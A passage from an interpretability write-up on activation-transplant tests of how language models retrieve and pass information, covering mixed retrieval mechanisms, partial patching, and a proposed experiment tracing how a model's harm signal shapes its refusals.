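Larger models may also mix several methods. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their prompts listed pairs such as "Ann loves ale" and "Joe loves jam", then asked what one person loves. They chose donors so that three methods of retrieval would give different answers: using the position in the list, the person's name, or a direct pointer to the answer. In Gemma-2-2B, tested on lists of 20 groups with three linked items each, position explained the results at the start and end of the list but only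 about 20% of them in the middle. A combination of all three methods predicted the models' outputs with 95% agreement. The test still works in such a model, but it gives the proportion of results each method explains instead of identifying a single method.

### What the test requires

The three-answer transplant requires a signal that researchers can isolate, though not an exclusive channel, and a question for which ignoring, relaying and combining the signal give different answers. The query tests also require a known place where the receiver reads the signal. Large models rarely meet all these conditions. Their components share one residual stream, so it is often unclear which component is the source and which is the receiver. If a fact is stored in the weights, researchers can't give the donor a different version of it just by rewriting the prompt, as He and Wu could when they changed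 who held the football.

Replacing only part of a signal can also make a pathway look less important than it is. In one variant of the workspace with several slots, transplanting a single packet produced 235 and 213 combined answers out of 512 in two models, while transplanting all the packets that the receiver reads produced 432 and 416. A weak result from one attention head or layer of a large model may therefore mean that the message is spread over several heads or layers. The donor probes on the image generator's memory table had a different limitation. They measured how much the predictions changed, but there was no specific combined answer to compare the predictions with.

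Refusal is especially hard to test this way because a model usually either refuses or complies, with no third answer. Researchers could create one by using a model that names the kind of harm when it refuses and replies in the language of the request. They could take the harm signal from a French request about weapons and insert it into an English request about drugs. An English refusal that mentions drugs would mean that the model had not used the signal, and a French refusal that mentions weapons would suggest relay. An English refusal that mentions weapons would suggest that later components had combined the transplanted signal with the English request.
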